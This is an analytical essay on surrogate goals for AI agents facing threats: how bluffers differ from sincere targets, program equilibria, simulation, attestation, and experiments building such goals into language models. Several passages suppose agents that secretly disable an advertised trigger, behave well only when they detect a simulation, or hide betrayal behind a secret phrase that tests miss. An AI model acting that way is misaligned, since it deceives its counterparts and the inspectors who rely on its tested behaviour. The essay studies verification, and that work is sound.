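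Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They wanted the models to ignore that goal unless someone was making a threat, so they tested them in situations where money might burn for ordinary reasons. Their best method changed the models' responses in these situations by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. They counted this as a success, which it was for the principal, but it leaves a threatener with almost nothing to observe. To detect even a five-percentage-point shift, an outsider would need well over a thousand observations of models with the goal and as many of models without it.

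Some people react strongly when others burn flags or holy books. Baumann suggests viewing this as a surrogate goal that stands in for the actual success of a country or religion, though he calls the example debatable and assumes that nobody planned it. If it is a surrogate goal, it is unusually credible, because whole populations share it and people get upset whether or not anyone is threatening them. It is also harmful, since people spend time and sometimes risk their lives over it.

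### Why spending doesn't separate sincere targets from bluffers

A target might accept some interference in order to be believed. Baumann mentions that an agent could spend resources on its surrogate goal to establish credibility, and describes this as a trade-off between the benefits of the goal and the waste. But a bluffing agent could spend resources in the same way, so spending alone doesn't prove that the goal is real.

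In the example with $1,000 of damage, a sincere target would pay up to $400 to be believed and a bluffer would pay up to $460. A bluffer can therefore match any sum that a sincere target is willing to spend. Increasing the threatened harm doesn't help, because it makes being believed more valuable to both by the same amount. The bluffer would still pay up to $60 more, because it saves that amount by never giving in.

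Spending can distinguish a sincere agent from a bluffer only if it costs the sincere agent less. Suppose Alice really hates platinum spheres, even when nobody is threatening her, and pays people to find and melt them. If she values the melting itself at 14 cents per dollar spent, spending $461 is a net loss to her of about $396, which is less than the $400 she gains from being believed. A bluffer gets no value from the melting and won't pay more than $460, so spending $461 shows that Alice is sincere.

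If Alice is an agent acting for someone else, though, her principal pays. The principal doesn't care about spheres, so it has spent $461 to save $400 and would have been better off with no surrogate goal. The same holds for any figures in this model, because the outlay must exceed what a bluffer gains, and a bluffer always gains more than a sincere principal saves.

Repeated threats can help distinguish sincere targets from bluffers, because a bluffer's gains may not last. Suppose threateners stop trusting a target that refuses its first three surrogate threats. A bluffer that refuses everything gains at most $1,380 before this happens. A sincere target refuses the first three only about 6% of the time, so if it expects ten threats, it gains about $3,800 on average. Visibly spending $1,500 at the start would then be worthwhile for a sincere target but not for a bluffer. The money could be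 spent on anything, not just spheres, so this signal doesn't interfere with the agent's behaviour. A cleverer bluffer would give in once or twice to get past the first three threats, so threateners would need to keep counting refusals after that.

### Announcing before the change

Baumann thinks it is easier to announce a surrogate goal before adopting it. Once Alice really dreads spheres, she has a reason to keep quiet about them, because telling people may lead to threats.

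The strength of this reason depends on what threateners would do if they didn't know about the change. The next table shows the average loss per threat as the agent counts it, assuming the agent dreads the surrogate outcome exactly as much as the original harm and the number of threats stays the same. A dormant surrogate goal switches on only when a threat arrives, so until then the agent counts losses as it did before the change.

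| What the agent does | Loss if the surrogate goal is already active | Loss if it is still dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal, and threateners know about it | $460 | $60 |
| Keeps the goal, and threateners don't know about it | $460 | $460 |
| Drops the goal openly | $460 | $460 |
| Drops the goal secretly, and threateners still believe in it | $1,000 | $0 |

An agent with an active surrogate goal gains nothing by telling people about it, since it now dreads the sphere as much as death. It wants secrecy if the news would attract new threateners, such as someone who would never kill Alice but would cast a sphere. Alice's principal still saves $400 per threat if people learn of the goal, so the principal should announce it before the agent can influence the decision.

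The principal may announce the change early and never go through with it. A careful principal would therefore arrange for someone to check afterwards, and would do so before making the change, because the changed agent has little reason to help with an inspection.

A dormant goal removes the motive for secrecy that an active goal creates, but it can give the agent a reason to lie. Before it receives a threat, the agent has only its original goal, and by that goal's standards a well-known trigger cuts its loss from $460 to $60. Baumann notes that such an agent doesn't seem to have an incentive to remove the trigger. I think this holds only if threateners would notice the removal. Otherwise, the agent could save another $60 by advertising the trigger and quietly disabling it. An agent with an active goal isn't tempted to do this, because its successor would refuse every surrogate threat and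 the spheres the agent dreads would appear every time.

Baumann also suggests building the surrogate goal into an AI system from the start, so that no earlier version of the agent has to announce a change. This might also help with the tap on the chest, because if a developer gives every copy of a system the same goal, a threatener can learn about one copy from dealing with the others. But foreknowledge independence is harder to show, because the developer knows about the goal while making every other design choice.

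### Whether the goal would last

Yudkowsky objected on Arbital that an AI would delete the added goal from its successor. The table suggests that this depends on how much weight the agent gives the goal. With equal weights, an agent with an active goal is indifferent between keeping it and openly dropping it, because the threats would only return to something it cares about just as much. In Yudkowsky's version, however, the added event is the worst possible one. If Alice counted a sphere as a $2,000 loss and still gave in 60% of the time, keeping the goal would cost her $860 per threat by her own count, so she would have a good reason to drop it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes surrogate goals as ones the agent cares about slightly more than its original goal, so the agent would have a slight reason to drop them.

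Yudkowsky suggested a repair in which the added goal could concern a kind of event that the designers don't otherwise care about but that would happen at least once anyway. The goal would have a weight low enough that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent the event. The AI then has a reason to keep the goal in its successor, since a successor without it wouldn't try to prevent these events. If the AI is otherwise nearly indifferent to keeping the goal, this small reason may be enough. The repair would also make the goal visible in ordinary behaviour, although a bluffer could easily imitate a small effort.

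The repair doesn't stop the agent from protecting its surrogate goal with another surrogate, which by the agent's own estimate would cut its loss from $460 to $60. Baumann suggests that the agent could value its new utility function for its own sake, which would solve both problems if someone can build such an agent. He also thinks that updateless agents avoid both problems entirely, because they never change their goals and so have nothing to delete. The threatener still has to find out whether such an agent really takes threats about spheres seriously, since the agent would lose less by pretending to.

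### Adopting the goal before other commitments

A true and believable announcement is useless if it comes after the other party has committed to its threat. Suppose the rival business has already paid an agency a non-refundable $100 to run hostile advertisements unless the owner leaves the market. The rival can't redirect its threat when it learns that the owner's agent hates to see money burned.

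Threateners may have reason to bind themselves early. Kokotajlo describes a race among agents who care only about the consequences of their actions. Each can influence the others by committing before they do, so each commits sooner than would be wise, when it still knows little. How early a commitment is depends on what the agent has learned about the others by then, not on clock time. He imagines two AIs that both resolve to punish bullies severely, but define bullying by different theories of a fair bargain. When they meet many years later, each sees the other's ordinary demands as bullying, and they go to war.

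Conditional commitments don't clearly solve this. Instead of each locking a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, two AIs could each promise to back down if the other turned out to have made an incompatible demand. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that both might refuse for fear that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more.

Surrogate goals are better suited to early adoption than most commitments. A principal can adopt one now and prove it later, because a surrogate goal that nobody believes in does no harm as long as it doesn't make the agent less likely to give in to the original threats in the meantime.

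The Center quotes Oesterheld's view that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before deciding on other commitments, so that whoever sets the bargaining policy has a stake in the threats that follow. A principal who knows that a surrogate goal is coming and fixes the agent's policy beforehand can save $60 per threat by instructing the agent to refuse every surrogate threat. An agent that already dreads spheres would not choose that policy, because it would raise the agent's average loss from $460 to $1,000. Threateners who know whether the goal or the policy came first can use that as evidence of whether the policy-setter had a stake in surrogate threats. The Center considers the argument plausible but unsettled, and it would matter more if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence.

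Rules that developers adopt for other reasons could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

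If a developer installs the surrogate goal before imposing the ban, the AI doesn't need the exception that would let it adopt the goal. The ban keeps the AI from dropping the goal, which gives threateners some reason to expect the goal to last. But they would also want to know that the people whose approval the AI needs can't quietly approve removing it.

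## Disclosing the agent's program: reading, simulation and proof

A bluffer can imitate an announcement, a clean record or a display that uses up resources. Imitation is harder when the other side can inspect the agent's rules for responding to threats. If the agent is software, outsiders can read, copy and run the code that contains those rules.

Take the business owner whose AI agent should mind the rival burning $100 as much as the rival spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Suppose the agent answers threats with this program:

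```
respond(demand, threat):
    if threat is "burn $X":
        threat = "spend $X on hostile advertisements"
    return decide(demand, threat)
```

The rival can tell from the program that both threats get the same treatment without knowing how `decide` works, as long as `decide` has no access to information that distinguishes the threats. Someone who could only watch the agent would need to see its responses to thousands of threats to establish this. The rival still has to confirm that the owner uses this program, and the program doesn't show whether the owner has made `decide` tougher.

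### Programs that read each other

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a program game, each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's text before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

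The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 2 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, so without programs each player does better by defecting. If both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", both get 3. If one player then submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching.

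Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same method to put a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) into effect. Their programs can contain an unusual instruction, which is to let the representative play a given game as well as it can. In their example of two countries that want the same desert, Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs:

| | Both demand the desert | One demands, the other yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
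| **Both have armies** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Neither has an army** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army gets 5 against an unarmed neighbour, who gets −5. Each parliament submits this program for its commission:

```
program(other_program):
    if other_program == this_program:
        return commission's choice in the modified game
    else:
        return "demand the desert, with an army"
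```

The program works in three steps:

1. It reads the other country's program and checks that the two are identical.
2. If they are, the commission chooses between demanding and yielding, without an army. Its instructions count a clash of demands as −3, as in a war, although each country really gets 1.
3. If they differ, the country sends an army to take the desert.

Neither parliament gains by departing from the agreement. One that submits a different program faces an army, and its best response is then to yield behind its own defences for a payoff of 0, which is no better than the worst it can get under the agreement. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

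Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can implement any SPI in a program equilibrium if default play gives each player at least its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other side can force on it when it responds as well as possible. In the desert example, this payoff is 0.

If the countries went back to the original game when their programs differed, which seems gentler than sending an army, one parliament could submit "always demand the desert, with an army". The other country's commission would read this and yield to avoid a war, and the first country would get 2. Sending an army when the programs differ removes the incentive to do this, but it makes mistakes very harmful. If the two parliaments mean the same thing but one adds a stray comma, both send armies and each gets −3.

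Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the other side's program instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. If each program waited for the other's answer, neither would finish. To avoid this, each can cooperate without running the other in, say, 5% of cases and copy the other's answer in the rest. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average.

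People can do something similar with contracts. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that each client's contract with its representative could refer to the other client's contract. Both clients could also sign a single contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed, which removes the risk that a stray comma keeps two contracts from matching. A more futuristic option is a smart contract, a program that anyone can inspect on a blockchain (a shared public ledger).

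A one-sided surrogate goal needs a simpler setup because the threatener doesn't have to submit a program. The threatener can be a person who reads the agent's instructions and then chooses a move.

### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé avoid the army. Their renegotiation programs bargain as they otherwise would, and look for something better only if bargaining fails:

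```
program(other_program):
    if other_program is not a renegotiation program:
        return my_default(other_program)
    outcome = result of both defaults playing each other
    if both propose the same improvement on outcome:
        return my part of that improvement
    return my part of outcome
```

In their example, two AI assistants have to agree on one of three meeting times. The first principal values the slots at 3, 1 and 1, and the second at 1, 3 and 1. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite because it expects the other to give way. If both insist, there is no meeting and each principal gets 0. But if both programs replace a failed meeting with the third slot, each principal gets 1.

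Being willing to renegotiate need not weaken a principal's bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a principal never expects to do worse by adding renegotiation to whatever program it was going to use. The main condition is that the principal is certain nobody will punish it for the addition, meaning that a counterpart who doesn't end up renegotiating treats the new program as it would have treated the old one. The principal then gets either the same outcome as before or a better one. Unlike an ordinary equilibrium, this finding doesn't require the two sides to predict each other correctly.

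Renegotiation can fail if the two sides insist on different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program. The final outcome is then chosen from the overlap between the two sets. Call an outcome efficient if no alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Under similar assumptions, each principal gets at least what it would get from its least preferred efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each principal at least 1. In general, no principal ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

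However, a guaranteed floor can encourage the other side to push harder. Suppose the first principal could settle for the second slot and get a certain 1. Insisting on the first slot yields 3 if the other side gives way and 0 if it doesn't, so insisting does better on average only if the other side gives way more than a third of the time. If a refusal instead leads to the third slot, insisting never yields less than 1, and there is no reason to settle. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the paper's second algorithm is open to this kind of exploitation because it offers its fallback unconditionally. The obvious fix is to offer the fallback only to counterparts who don't bargain harder because of it. The Center expects this to be straightforward but hasn't confirmed that it works formally.

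### What the program would have done otherwise

A program can apply that repair only if it has information about how its counterpart would have bargained without the fallback. The Center illustrates renegotiation with two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but after a refusal both attempt a takeover without using the device.

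Suppose the second AI would have demanded only 60% from a counterpart that didn't renegotiate. The first AI would then face a higher demand because it is willing to use the milder fallback. To rule this out, the first AI has to check how the second AI's program would respond to opponents it isn't facing. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's code and so can check this exactly.

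The check is easy for a short program. The reader finds the part that sets demands and confirms that the program uses it the same way whether or not the other side renegotiates. A trained neural network has no such identifiable part. An outsider can give it a description of a counterpart that refuses to renegotiate and see what it demands, but this tests only one case.

This difficulty is behind the Center's open question of whether counterparts could check only the goal if a principal left every bargaining decision to an AI with a surrogate goal. A claim about a neural network's goal is also a claim about what the network would do in situations that haven't happened. A tester with a copy of the network can create those situations, but nobody can rerun the principal's past to see what it would otherwise have demanded. Full delegation would therefore replace an untestable question with one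 that tests can at least partly answer, which would be progress if the principal can hand over enough decisions for the argument to hold.

### Access short of the full program

Principals may not want to publish their agents' programs, and threateners may not be able to understand them. Several weaker kinds of access are possible, and they prove different things:

| Kind of access | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
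|---|---|---|
| Running a copy in test cases | How that copy responded in those cases | How it responds in other cases, and whether the principal will use the same program |
| An inspector whom both sides trust | That someone who saw everything believes the claim | Whether the inspector understood what it saw |
| Hardware attestation, where a chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running | Which program was running on that chip at that moment | What the program will concede, and whether anyone acts on its answer |
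| A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a claim is true | That a sealed program gives a stated result or has a stated property | Anything the claim doesn't mention, including whether the principal uses that program |

### Running a copy

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) asked what happens if one player can pay to simulate another and learn exactly what it will do. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and a company called Bobble offers to manage it with an AI. If the AI cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses everything and Bobble takes $150,000. Alice can walk away, and without more information she should. Bobble then shares enough code that Alice could simulate the AI by hiring a programmer for $7,000.

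Bobble still cheats sometimes, because if it were always honest, Alice would skip the simulation to save $7,000, and Bobble could then cheat her. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble's AI defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both would get nothing if she walked away.

Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation is cheaper. At a cost of $1,000 she still does so five times in six, but Bobble's AI now defects only 1% of the time and her average gain rises to $23,750. In another equilibrium, Bobble usually defects and Alice leaves without checking. If Bobble pays Alice slightly more than the simulation costs her, she always checks and Bobble always cooperates. This supports the idea that a principal should pay for the inspection of its surrogate goal, although an inspector paid by the principal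 may not inspect it thoroughly.

Kovařík and his coauthors prove that simulation that takes few resources makes both sides better off in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. Their model assumes that the simulation predicts every random choice the agent will make, which is often unrealistic because the agent may have a source of randomness that outsiders can't copy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies simulation that reveals only the probability of each choice.

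In their version, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it defects. Suppose simulation costs Alice $2,000 and shows that the robot always cooperates. Bob could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it. He can keep lowering the rate to about 83.5%, because once Alice has spent the $2,000, trusting the robot is still slightly better for her than leaving. But trusting it then gains her only about $200 on average, which is less than the simulation cost. She foresees this and walks away, as she would have done if she couldn't simulate the robot.

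The same erosion could affect a surrogate goal. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a surrogate threat at half the cost, a threatener who has measured the target's concession rate will switch to the surrogate threat as long as that rate is above 56.4%. The principal can therefore lower the rate from 60% to just over 56.4%, so that the threatener gains almost nothing from having checked. The owner's program at the start of this section prevents this, because it can't give in less often to burned money without also giving in less often to advertisements.

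Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues found that simulation of this kind does help if Alice can also trust the robot partially, for example by keeping her money where it is harder to steal. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob, so he has a reason to keep it cooperating more often than that. A threatener has a similar option if it can start with a small demand and make a larger one only when it likes what it has measured.

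Simulation has other limits. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the other party might supply fake source code or change the program after sharing it. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real situation, because otherwise it could give in to every simulated threat, refuse every real one, and still pass every test. Keeping the two indistinguishable becomes harder as agents grow more capable.

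Simulation may still be the best available method when nobody can interpret the agent. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* imagined two neural networks of roughly human intelligence that exchange code. Neither can tell from the other's network whether it plans a betrayal, but each can place a copy of the other in a scenario where betrayal would benefit the copy. If 300 such tests produce no betrayals, the tester can be 95% confident that the agent would betray in less than about 1% of similar situations. The tests cannot detect an agent that betrays only when it sees a secret phrase that no test contained.

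### An inspector both sides trust

A threatener that can't understand the agent could rely on a third party that can. The same essay describes an arbitrator whose only task is to verify commitments, with far more computing power than any of the parties. The parties would build it together so that none could secretly bias it, or AI laboratories could set it up in advance. It wouldn't need to punish anyone, so parties with very different values might accept it.

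It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. The essay notes that the nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet researchers with billions of neurons each still can't fully explain its behaviour. A commenter replied that researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI's developer has every number in the network. Even so, the arbitrator might have to judge an agent's honesty partly from its history and from small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

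Such an arbitrator would be expensive and would have to grow along with the agents it inspects. The parties would pay for it only while the agreements it made possible were worth more than it cost. A network of ordinary agents that sell one another evaluations would be cheaper, and it could work because an agent may notice details that a more capable one misses.

The advantage of an inspector over publication is that the owner can let the inspector read the agent's full concession policy and report to the rival only that the agent responds to both kinds of threat in the same way.

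### Attestation and zero-knowledge proof

Attestation guards against the principal showing one program and running another. A manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It then uses the key to sign the fingerprint together with a random number the outsider has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old signature as new. The outsider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected. The outsider has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

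A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves. The rival could receive a valid attestation for an agent that never gives in. Attestation must therefore be combined with evidence about the program's behavior, such as a reading of the code, an inspector's report or a set of tests. Together they can show that the program that behaved well under inspection is the one now running.

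Reading an agent's program, simulating it or proving facts about it doesn't show that the agent's answer is binding, since the owner can still overrule it. The owner can also cheat if the agent decides partly at random. If the agent gives in 60% of the time, the owner can restart it until it refuses, which takes 2.5 attempts on average, and then present the refusal as genuine. Inspecting the program doesn't prevent this, because every attempt runs the program that the rival approved. The two sides can prevent it by generating the random number together and letting the agent answer only once.

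Zero-knowledge proofs help a principal who wants to keep the program secret. The principal first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the program without revealing it. It can then prove that the committed program gives a certain output for a certain input, without revealing anything else about the program. For a surrogate goal, it would be useful to prove that the program answers two matched threats in the same way, and the proof doesn't have to reveal whether that answer is yes or no.

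Each such proof covers only one pair of threats. Covering every possible pair requires a mathematical proof that the program can never treat the two kinds of threat differently. This is easy if a few lines of code translate one kind into the other, but hard if a large network has learned to treat them alike. It therefore makes sense to put the surrogate goal in a small, separate component, if the agent's design allows it, and leave the rest of the agent opaque.

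### What the program doesn't contain

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* lists several reasons why access to an agent's internals may not be enough. Early work on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have compact designs with explicit goals that others could read. But developers have made progress mainly by training large networks, which may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. These systems may even be worse at trusting one another than people, who share an evolutionary history and adapted to live in groups.

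The essay suggests that this could change, because advanced systems might redesign themselves to be easier to understand if transparency won them better deals. Early systems would then be poor at making credible commitments, and their successors much better. Another commenter was more optimistic about early systems and thought that scrutinising a network might be easier than hiding intentions in one. The commenter also suggested that self-modification need not matter if an agent commits in advance, for instance through a blockchain, to using a particular network for the decision.

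Even if a redesigned agent is fully readable, its owner could have changed its circumstances beforehand. Suppose the business owner would lose $150 by leaving the market and $400 from the hostile advertisements, so an agent that weighs these losses should leave. Before disclosing the agent, the owner signs a lease with a $300 penalty for early departure. Leaving now costs $450, more than the $400 loss from the advertisements, so the agent refuses. The rival could read every line of the program without finding anything wrong, because the lease that causes the refusal is not part of the program.

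The rival can ask for the lease but can't ask for everything that might matter. The essay's author considers it impossibly strict to require disclosing all relevant context, because even tiny differences in two agents' beliefs may turn out to be important. Checking an agent one component at a time has a similar weakness, since the rest of the agent might use a trustworthy component deceptively.

These problems are worse when the target understands neural networks better than the threatener does, because the target can then hide its intentions even in code that the threatener has in full. One partial remedy is to train a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. The other side then sees which behaviour the training rewards, so it doesn't have to work out the delegate's goals from the finished network. But a more general agent, whose training nobody watched, would probably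 have to carry out whatever the delegate agrees to.

### The price of being readable

A principal that makes its agent readable also reveals how to exploit it. If the rival can see that the agent would give up as much as $390 to prevent the advertisements, it will demand $390.

Disclosure can leave both sides worse off. In another example from Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, two partners could earn 100 each from a joint business. One of them would then protect the money with a four-letter password. If the other can simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money, and she refuses to start the business because she expects this. A simulation that revealed only probabilities would do no harm here, because it would show that the password is random but not which one she picked. Likewise, an agent that decides partly at random is safer disclosing how often it gives in than letting the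 threatener predict each answer.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. An agent built this way might show its concession policy only to a program that provably won't use it to demand more.

An owner who can prove a surrogate goal can also prove a refusal to give in. If the rival can read the owner's program, the owner could submit one with a single instruction, never to leave the market. A rival who read it before committing to the threat would have no reason to spend $100. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example where the player who can simulate gets 2 and the other gets 1 as long as nobody simulates. Free simulation creates a second equilibrium, in which the other player commits to a different move and the payoffs are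 reversed. This gives a threatener another reason not to look at a target's program, even if looking is free.

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a target with a readable program might settle for a surrogate goal instead of refusing everything because the other side may not accept a refusal. People often reject insultingly small offers even when they would gain by accepting them, and a player who can't write elaborate commitments may still be determined to punish anyone who uses them against it. A reputation for resisting coercion is useful, and so is one for accepting SPIs. A surrogate goal gives the threatener nothing to punish, provided that the principal hasn't also made the agent tougher.

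Threateners can also use readable programs to prove that they will follow through. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that elaborate verification still favours cooperation over extortion, because it usually needs some effort from the party that has to be convinced. Two firms that want a deal will inspect each other's agents, but a victim doesn't want to study proof that a threat is real. A kidnapper also can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable promise to kill the hostages. The exception is a mechanism simple enough for anyone to understand at a glance, such as a non-refundable payment to an advertising agency.

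## Surrogate goals in language-model agents: what was built and what an outsider could check

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build a surrogate goal into several language models. They wanted the models to treat a threat to burn money exactly like a threat to spend the same sum on harming the user. They knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

The results appeared in April 2026, but the models used date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Models have improved greatly since then, so we can learn little about current systems from the exact scores. The designs are still useful because they differ in how much a threatener could verify.

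### The threats

The researchers used 101 scenarios. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and people reviewed them twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, David runs a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants him to pay for a listing in its directory. Each scenario has three versions:

- **Ordinary threat:** ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself.
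- **Surrogate threat:** ScamCo will burn the same amount of its own money.
- **Pointless threat:** the threatener will waste the money on something neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers collected 20 answers from a model for each threat and counted how often it gave in. If a model declined to answer, they asked again, up to 20 times.

In early trials, some unmodified models never gave in to threats. A surrogate goal is trivial for such a model because it already treats all threats alike. Other models gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote long instructions telling the models to act rationally for the user, ignore threats that do the user no harm, and give in when refusing would be far worse. The models then gave in to some threats and refused others.

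Both problems matter to a threatener. If a page of instructions can make a stubborn model give in, another page can reverse that, so a threatener needs to see the instructions as well as the model. And an agent that gives in when someone threatens to burn money may give in to any threat. The threatener gains from this at first, but the owner has good reason to correct it, and the correction could also end the concessions to surrogate threats. Testing the agent with a few pointless threats would reveal whether it has this weakness.

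### Three ways to build the goal

The simplest method was a single prompt. It instructed the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of its own money the same as the threatener spending $1,000 to harm the user, and to ignore this rule in every other situation.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means they trained it further on chosen examples. They used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. They paired each surrogate threat with the kind of response that the matching ordinary threat would get, including the written reasoning. If the unmodified model gave in to an ordinary threat two times in ten, two in ten of the examples for the surrogate threat had to show it giving in. Other examples taught the model to keep responding to ordinary threats as before and to refuse pointless ones.

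The researchers compared three sources for these responses: GPT-3.5's own answers to ordinary threats, GPT-4's answers to ordinary threats, and GPT-4's answers to surrogate threats when given the surrogate-goal prompt. Because of that prompt, the answers from the third source reasoned openly about surrogate goals.

The last method was a three-step procedure. Each step ran in a separate context, meaning that the model saw only the text for that step:

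1. **Detect:** the model decides whether someone is threatening to burn their own money.
2. **Translate:** if so, the model rewrites the scenario so that the threatener makes an ordinary threat at the same cost. It must leave everything else unchanged, including any sign that the threatener is bluffing.
3. **Respond:** the model reads the rewritten scenario, with no mention of surrogate goals, and decides whether to give in.

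The researchers also tried this procedure with a copy of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned to translate, using 71 scenarios for training and 30 for testing.

### How closely the responses matched

For each scenario, the researchers compared how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. They then averaged the squared differences over all scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points, because its square root is about 0.03.

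Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a concession rate. If a model gave in to both kinds of threat exactly 60% of the time, two sets of 20 answers would still differ by chance. The average squared difference would be 0.024, the same as for a real gap of about 15 points measured without noise. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise. The corrected estimate is right on average, although a single one can be below zero.

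Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 was the stronger model.

The researchers also checked whether the surrogate goal affected anything else. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn although nobody was making a threat. In 266 of these, someone planned to burn it, for instance as performance art, and in the other 950 it might burn by accident.

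| Test | Single prompt | Fine-tuning | Three-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate threats get the same response as ordinary ones did | Much worse than the others | Best | Close second |
| Responses to ordinary threats stay the same | Poor | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| The model doesn't give in to pointless threats more often | Varies between models | Good | Good |
| Change in behaviour when money might burn without a threat | Just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without | About 9% | At most 1–5% |
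| Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge | Sometimes much lower | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Claude 3 Opus's scores on the general tests fell the most when it had the single prompt, mainly because it declined to answer more questions. GPT-4's scores did not fall. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall because it matches the ordinary responses almost as well as fine-tuning does and has the smallest side effects.

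One weak result for the three-step procedure is that GPT-3.5 often refused to translate a threat, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. Current models might refuse less often, but a threatener should still ask what the agent does when a step fails. If the agent ignores any threat it fails to translate, the surrogate threat becomes ineffective.

### What the score leaves out

A low squared difference is good evidence that a method works in general, but a threatener also needs to know the direction of the error, which squaring removes. Only an agent that gives in too rarely hurts the threatener. In the earlier example where the surrogate threat costs half as much as the original, the threatener goes back to the original threat if the agent gives in to surrogate threats less than 56.4% of the time instead of 60%. An agent that gives in 64% of the time does the threatener no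 harm.

Averaging can also hide a large failure. A score of 0.001 could mean that every scenario is off by three points, or that 99 scenarios match perfectly and one is off by 32. A threatener in a situation like that one would be badly misled.

The scores are also uncertain. If every scenario had a concession rate near 60%, the margin of error with 101 scenarios would be about 0.007, which corresponds to a difference of eight points. The real margin is smaller the more often models nearly always or nearly never give in to a scenario's threat, but the experiment probably couldn't detect a difference of three or four points.

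A major strength of the comparison is that it uses the unmodified model as its baseline. A threatener who suspects that a principal has made its agent tougher normally has to imagine the unmodified agent, because nobody built it. Here both versions exist, so an outsider with copies can test whether adding the surrogate goal changed how often the agent gives in. The test doesn't reveal whether the principal chose an unusually stubborn model, or wrote stubborn instructions for it because it planned to add the surrogate goal.

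### Inspecting the three-step procedure

Oesterheld and colleagues write that a surrogate goal has to be credible, but they didn't test whether a threatener would find theirs credible. What follows is inference from their designs.

The three-step procedure translates a surrogate threat before deciding how to respond, as the short program in the previous section did with a threat to burn money. The responding model is not told that the threat was a surrogate, so if detection and translation are sound, an inspector can confirm that the agent treats surrogate and ordinary threats equally.

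Detection and translation now depend on language models, which make mistakes, but an inspector can see those mistakes because each translation is text that a person can compare with the original threat. In the half-cost example, the agent's concession rate can fall from 60% to 56.4% before the threatener loses interest. If the agent ignores every surrogate threat that it fails to detect or translates badly, these steps can therefore fail up to 6% of the time. About 50 varied test threats without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 6%. Detecting the drop from the agent's decisions alone would take thousands of test threats.

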